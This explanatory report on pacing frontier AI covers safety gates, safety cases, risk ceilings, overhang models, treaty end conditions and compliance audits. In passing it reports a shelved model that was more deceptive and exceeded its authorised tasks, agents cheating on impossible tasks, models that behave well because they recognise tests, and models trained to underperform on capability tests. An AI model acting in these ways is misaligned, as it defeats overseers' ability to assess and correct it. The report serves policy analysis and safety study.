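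The six-week delay was mainly meant to make time for safety work, however. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will use the time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior capabilities researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards work. If that work goes well, the six weeks could reduce risk by more than delay alone would.

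### Promises to stop at a threshold

Most safety gates are based on the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if those protections are not ready.

In Karnofsky's main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not keep the model. In practice, it would have to pause development as the model approached that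 capability. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on this rule, because it imposes little burden until then.

It is difficult to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. The most direct test would be to have novices try to make a real weapon, so developers use easier tasks instead. A model that cannot answer an expert's questions about biology is unlikely to be a good substitute for the expert. But passing the easier tests does not show that a model has reached the threshold. Once a model passes them, as models now do in several areas of biology, the developer knows much less about how close it is.

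By 2024, three leading companies had published promises of this kind. OpenAI said it would deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and keep developing only those at "high" or below. Anthropic committed to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safety standards. Google DeepMind said it would put development on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left it more choice.

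*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%. The reviewers graded the written policies, so a company that behaved better than it promised would get no credit for the difference.

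The promises to halt were among the vaguer commitments. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, so their standards could all fall together. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

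Companies have kept revising these promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Publishing these changes is an improvement, because Stelling and colleagues had complained that outsiders cannot tell a reasonable update from a retreat without a record. In the autumn, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. It has since announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training run, but it has not stopped its research. Amodei's November essay includes a looser promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but nobody outside the company could tell when that condition had been met.

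Companies sometimes hold models back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Anthropic has also paused general releases until its misuse filters improve, and Constantin reports that the pause has delayed some launches.

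These cases show that a company can act on a bad test result even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. But both gates applied only to release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the interruption for customers was short. OpenAI also set the standards itself, and a company under more commercial pressure could lower them.

### Safety cases and what they can establish

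A test can reveal that a model is dangerous, but a developer who wants to continue has to argue that it is safe enough. That argument is the safety case. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds:

- **Inability:** the model lacks the capability to cause the harm.
- **Control:** the model could cause the harm, but safeguards would prevent it.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to try.

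An inability argument is the easiest to make, and each more capable model weakens it. Control and alignment arguments have to take its place.

Anthropic has published documents close to safety cases since October 2025. That month, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own at "very low, but not fully negligible". In the August 2026 report, the case on misalignment rests on eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in most situations without the company knowing. Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experiments in deliberately bad training, how the company trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

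Several weaker arguments can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each of four such arguments had a 20% chance of being misleading (an invented figure), the chance that all four were misleading would be less than 0.2%. But if the models recognise when someone is testing them, their good behaviour may make several of the arguments misleading at once, and the chance that all four are misleading could be much closer to 20%. Anthropic's report lists this kind of awareness as a limitation.

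In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, the outside reviewer METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A safety gate has to work before any such record exists, especially for a model that a company plans to use only in-house.

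METR's October review of the August report is the best evidence so far of how well anyone can assess these risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, more than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

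Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their verdict still poses a problem for safety gates, because it rests mostly on the argument that the model is unable to cause serious harm, and that argument will stop working at about the time a gate matters most.

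METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In November METR published a closer look at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers saw extensive private data, but much of what Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. A gate that depends on a threshold can therefore fail simply because informed people disagree about whether a model has crossed it, even when they have extensive access to the company's data.

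### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project would ideally replace separate thresholds with one limit on total risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from everything a company does, and the government might require the risk of existential catastrophe to stay below, for example, 1% each month.

The advantage of this system is that companies could choose how to stay under the limit. A company might use an algorithm that was ten times less efficient but safer, or advance quickly when it had a strong safety case. Under a compute cap, it would get no credit for either choice. The AI Futures Project calls this system the ideal one if governments execute it well, but ranks it as the hardest to execute and warns that subjective estimates leave room for abuse or mistakes by a malicious or incompetent government.

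The example would need more detail before it could be a rule. If the limit applied to each company separately, five companies at 0.9% a month would together create a monthly risk of about 4.4%, assuming the risks are independent. Assessors would also have to distinguish a risk of 0.5% a month from one of 2%. METR's reviewers could say only that the present risk was low, and forecasters of human-caused epidemics gave annual probabilities that differed by a factor of 200. With estimates this imprecise, a company and its regulator could disagree in good faith about whether development was legal.

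### Whether to rely on gates or on waiting

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues that gates act too late. Westover compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, which is safe only if the brakes work as well as expected. Thieves could also steal a company's algorithms before it had built any model dangerous enough to trigger the gate. And rivals may not believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice and makes an agreement easier to reach.

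This objection applies fully to a gate on deployment alone. Amodei's version also covers training, and he would require a risk assessment, including a review of security, each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally. That would catch some dangers earlier, but it would do little about the theft of algorithms, because a company can discover new ones between training runs.

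Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to make judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, so they would probably officially approve dangerous models. They might also favour some companies over others. He adds that gates could block development for too long and let an adversary get ahead. An unclear standard can lead to both errors, approving dangerous models and blocking development for too long.

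Amodei is more optimistic. He thinks a model's danger depends heavily on how carefully its developers train it, examine it and hold it back, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". METR's reviews support Westover about the current state of assessment. But Westover's objection is strongest against a rule that lets a company continue after it makes a persuasive case. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra required only tests that the model failed, not a complete theory of safety. Gates can work in this limited way now, provided developers cannot treat a passed test as proof of safety.

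The best reply to Westover is that only gates, which require safety tests before the next step, address risk directly. Waiting periods and compute caps limit speed as a proxy for risk, so they hold back safe and dangerous models equally. A waiting period can end on schedule even if testers have found that the model deceives them. Westover wants companies to develop risk assessment into a proper science, but in the meantime he would impose a simple limit, such as a six-month wait, a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research, or a tight cap on research compute.

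A fixed wait and a safety test would each make up for a weakness in the other. The wait would apply to every significantly better model, even if testers found nothing wrong, and a failed test would keep the model out of AI research for longer. The 90 days at the top of Amodei's range may be too short for outside assessors to finish their work. METR published its conclusions about the risk from automated research at Anthropic on 5 November, 113 days after the mid-July date they apply to, though Anthropic spent part of that time writing its own report. If the wait ended only after outside assessors had reported, a company in a hurry would have a reason to give them what they needed early.

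## When a slowdown starts, what the time is for, and when it ends

A waiting period begins with each new model and ends after a set number of days. A slowdown of the whole industry needs its own start and end, which depend on what people plan to do with the time. Researchers may have little to study if it starts too early, but the models may already be too dangerous to study safely if it starts too late.

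### What could start a slowdown

A trigger is the stated condition that brings a restriction into force. The simplest trigger is a date, such as January 2027, when Larsen and Dean's cap on capabilities research would begin. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but it stays fixed however fast models improve, and companies can prepare for it. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a halt in training might stockpile AI-generated data to train on later.

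A capability trigger follows the technology more closely. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should apply by roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but all want a moderate trial now. The milestone is hard to observe because no company will ever face that choice. The team also worries that models may pass more dangerous milestones before people agree they have passed this one.

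Test scores are easier to read. Calero would combine several measures, such as the growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index (which merges many benchmarks into one scale), the effect of AI on researchers' productivity, and the share of compute that companies use for internal research. These measures can give conflicting results. In August 2026, IFP noted that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking did not yet show a speed-up. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the same tasks, which would bring out the hidden ability.

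A threshold works better if people start measuring before they reach it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes that companies look for early warning signs and pause when they find them, unless the necessary protections are already in place.

An incident is the trigger most likely to persuade politicians. The attack on Hugging Face convinced people whom years of forecasts had not. But a slowdown with this trigger can't start until something has gone wrong and someone has noticed, and OpenAI discovered most of its own incidents months late. The trigger also gives companies a reason not to report incidents, because a company that reports one stops the whole industry, including itself. A government would need mandatory reporting and outside monitoring before it could rely on this trigger.

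The remaining option is to let an official or a public body decide. People can weigh evidence that no formula covers, but they may take too long. Calero therefore suggests automatic circuit-breakers, or a schedule set in advance that tightens or loosens the limits unless someone overrides it. The best arrangement is probably an automatic start that an official can cancel. The slowdown would go ahead even if the official hesitated, and the official could end it within days if the test scores proved misleading.

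Someone has to create the power to slow AI before anyone needs to use it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues for "building the brakes" now, whether or not anyone turns out to need them. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote this in a personal capacity.) Calero mentions the opposite worry, that a government with the power to slow AI will use it even when another tool would work better.

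### The critical window and the overhang

Calero calls the best time for a slowdown the "critical window." During this period, models are close enough to dangerous capabilities for researchers to learn a great deal from them, but are not yet very dangerous. The window has no clear start or end, and people may not know when they are in it. It also differs between harms. For unemployment, it might start when the first workers lose their jobs and politicians become willing to act.

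Calero's main objection to the six-month pause proposed in 2023 is that it would have come before the window. A pause that ends too early delays the window without lengthening it, and may even shorten it, because companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better methods while training is stopped. This overhang makes progress faster than usual when training resumes.

Gan's model shows how this could happen. It covers the period between the Automated Coder and AI that surpasses human experts in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. Suppose that the critical window is the last third of this period. Gan's formula then gives these results for a complete halt in capabilities research:

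| Halt | Period ends | Time spent in the window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Six months, from the start | Month 20.4 | 5.1 months |
| Six months, from month 12 | Month 22.4 | 10.4 months |

The early halt takes six months but delays the end by only 2.4 months, and it shortens the window by almost a month. The same halt inside the window lengthens it by more than four months. If compute did not grow at all, the early halt would leave the window unchanged at six months.

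A slowdown that never fully stops research has the same problem to a lesser degree. If a company halved the share of its compute used for capabilities research, Gan's period would last 4.1 months longer, compared with 7.5 months longer if compute were not growing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same model, makes the general point that a company that slows down reaches each later capability with more compute.

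The overhang also makes a slowdown harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries become able to break the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, beyond any government's control.

People disagree about how large the overhang would be. PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* quotes Nora Belrose's warning that the overhang could cause a sudden jump in capabilities. PauseAI replies that there are strong arguments against this, and that it also wants to pause the relevant improvements in computing. Pausing those improvements would work, but it would extend the limit from a few AI companies to the chip industry.

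Calero expects the overhang to grow more slowly in a long slowdown. If companies cannot use more chips for research, they may order fewer, which would slow improvements in chips because chip makers improve their products partly by making large numbers of them. The effect would be small during a six-month pause, since companies order chips well in advance, but it could matter over five years. It would be weaker if customers bought all the computing power that researchers gave up, because companies would still have the chips and could move them back to research as soon as the limits ended. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder".

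The overhang is therefore a good argument against a short, early pause and against ending any slowdown suddenly. It is a weaker argument against a limit that loosens in small steps, such as Calero's cap on research compute, which rises a little each year, because each step releases only part of what has built up.

### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks supporters of a pause had no good answer in 2023 to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" His answer for 2026 is that companies would study current models to learn how to build safe ones, outside evaluators would confirm the results, and the public would have time to decide how to use the technology.

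This list of activities is reasonable, but it doesn't include a result that would show whether the time was well spent. A company could postpone a training run by six weeks and learn nothing about how to stop its agents from cheating. Anyone who asks for a year should be able to say what they expect to know by the end, for example how to train a model that does not cheat on impossible tasks even when its safeguards are off.

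Other groups want the time for more than alignment. IFP would use the staff and compute freed by a slowdown to spread existing AI more widely, make models safer, and prepare society for the next ones. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads that team, argues for about a decade to solve alignment, share the benefits of AI and keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power. An extra year or two might be enough for some of Amodei's research, but hardly for Kokotajlo's goals.

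Gan's estimate that extra safety compute could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% is one attempt to put a number on what safety research could achieve. If the danger at full speed is only 25%, the chance falls to 14%. Both results depend on these assumptions:

- At first, a company uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.
- The extra safety compute comes from customers, who may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.
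- Half of what safety researchers learn needs no compute of its own. The rest has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
- Safety knowledge never becomes outdated as models improve.
- The danger ends when the 18-month period does.

The most important assumption is how quickly safety research reduces the danger. At the starting share, each month of research multiplies all later hazard rates by e^(−0.086), which halves them about every eight months. Gan had no measurement of this rate, and chose it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. In the AI Futures Project's example, the 40% came from a system of safety cases. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a year's pause. If safety research were half as productive, the same pause would lower the chance only to about 57%.

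Gan's equations also give a rule for deciding whether to wait another month. Waiting exposes people to current models for another month, but it gives researchers time to make every later model safer. At Gan's rate, a month of research removes about 8% of the danger still ahead, so waiting reduces the total risk as long as the danger from current models that month is less than that. Early on, when models are fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, the rule strongly favours waiting.

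This seems to conflict with the idea of a critical window late in development. The difference is that Gan assumes researchers learn equally fast from weak and strong models, so early knowledge is the most valuable because it protects against everything that follows. Amodei and Calero think researchers learn much more from strong models. Bostrom agrees, and expects very rapid progress in the first weeks or months after researchers have the actual system to work on, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then slower progress as they run out of easier problems.

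Nobody has measured which view is right, but researchers could start by checking how well safety methods developed on last year's models work on this year's. An early slowdown is worth more than Amodei thinks if most of them still work, but if most fail, it's better to save the delay for later.

### The cost of waiting

Even a slowdown that works has a downside, because it delays advanced AI that might save lives. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

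His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it now increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. The calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but hardly anyone who wants a slowdown has to choose between those two.

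Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it is 50% and halves each year, the best delay is almost four years. So the formula can favour a longer delay than Amodei wants, even though it counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom would put most of the delay at the end, though. He would move quickly until the system exists, and then wait for months or a few years before using it fully.

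A rougher calculation needs fewer assumptions. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then save more of the people now alive than it would let die if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Anyone who thinks the danger is large and that researchers can reduce it should therefore accept the delay, but someone who puts the total risk below 0.75% should not.

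Both calculations leave out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and comparatively little from a delay. Bostrom told readers of the LessWrong version of his paper, *optimal timing for superintelligence*, that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered. But a delay leaves the world exposed for longer to other catastrophes that superintelligence might prevent, such as an engineered pandemic. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and to increase it otherwise.

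A temporary slowdown would also do much more harm if it never ended. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each delay seems reasonable at the time, and the officials deciding may be neither old nor ill, so they personally lose little by waiting.

### Conditions for ending a slowdown

A relaxation condition specifies when a restriction will be loosened or ended. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for examples in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these treaties specifies the conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. They mostly explain how a country can leave, or how long the treaty lasts before the parties decide whether to extend it. An AI agreement would therefore need a provision that these treaties lack.

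Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here from most to least important. A condition should track the real level of risk, even when companies try to manipulate it (accuracy). It should leave countries enough freedom that they are willing to sign (sovereignty). Everyone should be able to tell when it has been met (verifiability). It also helps if earlier treaties have used the condition successfully (precedent).

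| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

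A fixed term is the easiest to apply, but the risk may be no lower when the term ends. Companies that expect it to end can spend the last year preparing to race. If the agreement limits only training compute, and training methods keep improving threefold each year, a training run using the same compute would be 243 times as effective at the end of a five-year term as at the start.

An absence of incidents is limited evidence for lifting the restrictions, because it shows only that the models people were allowed to build were safe, not that stronger ones would be. Someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could also cause an incident on purpose.

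Progress in safety is the most accurate condition because it is closest to what people care about, but it is hard to define. Finke suggests several versions, such as mathematical proof that a model will not produce certain outputs, a full explanation of how it produces them, or a test in which well-paid experts fail to make it misbehave. Such a test can mislead, as it did in an experiment by Zou and colleagues that Finke describes. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, and none of them got answers to all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people got all ten answers within five days. Such a test should therefore be open to anyone before a government relies on it.

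Because nobody can yet write a good definition, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to write one. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. Allowing time for a hard question is sensible, but this plan gives too much power to a country that wants to race. That country could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension, and be free of the limits after five years. It would be safer for the limits to stay in place during a disagreement and loosen slowly on a schedule, which would also release the overhang gradually.

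Countries could also leave earlier, after extraordinary events and with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up. It would still have to build a data centre, and the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months. With a longer notice period, members could still be bound by the agreement while the outsider overtook them. But the remaining members would have only four months' warning that another member was about to resume. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

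Carlsmith also points out that stopping development and approving the next step are different jobs. A ban needs inspectors who can find forbidden training runs. Approving a new model requires them to understand it in detail, and companies and countries may not want to share that much detail with rivals. Governments could design the approval process later if they were sure a ban would hold for decades. If it might hold for only a few years, they need to design the approval process along with the ban.

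### Scientific consensus and public support

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support and a scientific consensus on safety. Both conditions are reasonable, but neither is specific enough for anyone to tell when it has been met.

Someone would have to decide which scientists count toward the consensus, what question they answer and how many must agree, and each choice would affect the result. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build the next ones, but a panel without them would lack much of the relevant knowledge. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts today would give contradictory answers and no clear majority, although opinions may converge as the risks become more apparent.

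A workable version might have a panel of 50 experts, chosen in equal numbers by the countries involved, with no financial stake in an AI company. Each year they would say whether human extinction within 25 years was less likely with the restrictions than without them, and the restrictions would loosen if fewer than a fifth said yes. (These numbers are illustrative.) Finke warns that governments may disagree with such a council about which risks matter most and how cautious to be. That is a problem, but they would at least be disagreeing about a published answer to a known question.

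Public support is easier to measure because pollsters can ask people about it, as they did in the poll released with the statement. But a poll's result depends on its wording, and the statement specifies neither a percentage nor which countries' publics have to agree. Finke notes that polling on limits to AI is sparse in most countries. In a democracy, a vote in the national legislature would be a clearer test, but it would not measure public opinion in China.

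The two conditions could also conflict. If scientists agreed that a design was safe but the public still opposed it, the prohibition would continue for lack of public consent. The signers may well intend this, because people can reasonably object to being replaced by a machine even if it works exactly as its makers planned.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The US government has paused one kind of dangerous research and later allowed it to resume. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists alter a virus to make it more contagious or more deadly, partly to learn how a pandemic might begin. Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and that the outcry in 2012 led to a year-long moratorium on research on the virus. On 17 October 2014, the White House science office and the health department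 announced a review of the whole field and paused funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS.

A series of safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and bird flu prompted the pause (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). Burki points out, however, that none of the widely publicised accidents of 2014 involved gain-of-function work. The accidents were a good reason to worry about laboratory escapes, but the pause did not address what caused them.

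The pause applied only to federal funding for experiments on three kinds of virus, so it did not stop experiments with other funding. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that it affected 21 projects. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), ten of these projects, on influenza or MERS, later received exceptions.

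Even with so few projects, officials had to make difficult judgements. An article by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, describes a grant to EcoHealth, a research organisation that planned to insert fragments of bat coronaviruses into MERS, one of the three named viruses. NIH managers sent the plan to a review committee, and together they decided that the pause did not apply. An AI slowdown would require many more such judgements, because a company may run thousands of experiments that are partly about safety and partly about capabilities.

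Government officials used the pause to assess the risks and benefits of the experiments, according to the NIH, as quoted in Relias Media's *Is It Safe?* On 19 December 2017 the health department published rules for funding decisions, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that these rules were a condition for lifting it. Under the rules, an independent panel would examine each proposal involving an enhanced pandemic pathogen before the department considered it. Some experts still wanted answers to other questions, such as how to publish the results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

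The pause ended because officials had a procedure for reviewing the experiments, and nobody had to show that the experiments had become safe. Setting up a procedure is much easier than reaching a scientific consensus. The equivalent for AI would be to end a slowdown once a working system of safety gates existed, and the value of that policy would depend on how good the gates were.

Two differences make the precedent harder to apply to AI. The government could stop the virus research by withholding funding, but AI companies pay for their own research, so stopping them would probably require a law. The government also took 38 months to produce its rules, more than twice as long as the period from the Automated Coder to superhuman AI in Gan's scenario, so officials would have to write most of the rules for AI before the pause began.

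## Checking that companies comply

Officials who enforced the 2014 pause on virus research knew which projects to examine, because the government was paying for them. No regulator has a similar list of an AI company's projects. How much an inspector would have to find out depends on what the law limits.

| Restriction | What an inspector has to observe | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on a training run | The number of operations in each run | Chips that nobody has declared |
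| Cap on the share of compute for capabilities research | The purpose of every job, and the total number of chips | Much research improves both safety and capabilities |
| Minimum share for serving customers | Whether the customers are real, and whether the results go back into training | The inspector has to follow data as well as chips |
| Waiting period | When a model finished training, and which model did each piece of research | Customers may use a model that the company's own researchers may not |
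| Speed limit | Test scores of all models, including unreleased ones | Imprecise measurements |
| Ban on certain research | What people and AI agents are trying to discover | Small experiments leave few traces |

Amounts of compute are the easiest to check, because chips can be counted and few companies own enough of them to train a frontier model. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors can verify, now or in the near future, how much compute a developer has and how the developer allocates it.

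A waiting period needs a reliable start date, which is easy to establish if the company sends an auditor a fingerprint of each model's weights. Checking what the model did afterward is harder. The AI Futures Project says auditors would have to look at a model's activity and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with some practice, but it would drop the exceptions for testing and safety research if they made the rule too easy to game.

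Speed is even harder to measure. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a law had capped progress at twice the earlier rate, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic was breaking it, even after eleven weeks inside the company.

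### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A verified compute allocation disclosure is a regular report, checked by an outside auditor, of how a company divides its compute. Lifland argues that nearly every pacing plan needs one, unless the plan is as drastic as switching off the chips. A company could use hidden chips to break almost any limit, so the auditor has to establish that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others.

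Lifland is right about waiting periods, research caps and gates on training, which all concern work inside the company. But a gate on public release needs no such records, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model.

Larsen and Dean describe how the system would work:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the entry includes the person responsible, the type of chip, the chip-hours used, the code and the datasets. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies the agent. One research job in their example takes 96,000 chip-hours.
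2. The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. AI and human reviewers then class each job by whether it helps to improve capabilities, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
3. An outside auditor tests the records, for example by examining a sample of jobs.
4. The company publishes a summary, perhaps every two weeks. It gives the share of compute for each use, the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 projects, chosen at random from those that the company says do not improve capabilities. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be chosen.

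Publishing a random sample is a good check on how the company classifies its work. If 2% of the compute in this group is really capabilities research, a sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including some of it (1 − 0.98³⁰), and six reports, covering about three months, together have a 97% chance. This assumes that each report uses a fresh sample and that readers can recognise capabilities research from the company's own description.

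An auditor can't find unlogged jobs by sampling the log, so the auditor also has to check the total chip-hours. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If 7% of them are idle, the logged jobs should add up to about 31.2 million. If they add up to only 29.2 million, the company has to explain 2 million missing chip-hours, or 6% of its compute. The auditor needs to know how many chips the company owns or rents, which means seeing its purchases and its contracts with cloud providers.

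Larsen and Dean do not think the basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much more reason to cheat. A trial could test their estimate that stronger audits would keep the error to about 6%. Staff would deliberately mislabel a known amount of compute, and the auditor would try to find it.

Besides unlogged compute and misclassified research, the auditor has to guard against executives who lie and employees who hide work from the executives. Customers' privacy also limits the audit, because the log would not include conversations the company has promised not to keep. Larsen and Dean would attach legal liability to the reports, and they expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully themselves.

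Companies may also object to publishing the figures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about compute and training as an example of what the company keeps confidential for commercial reasons. Lifland would prefer public reports but considers the auditors' check more important. A company could therefore begin by showing its records only to outsiders it has already given access.

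### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September plan includes embedded evaluators, outside assessors whom he calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who test only a finished model also learn little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use.

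According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and use it, and talk directly to employees. They can then check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic admits that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators may see, how they should report or who should pay them.

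Anthropic has put several arrangements in place since Amodei's essay:

- On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation.
- On 15 October it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and workspace.
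- It is also working with the evaluator SecureBio, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Other companies are expected to follow. Companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month.

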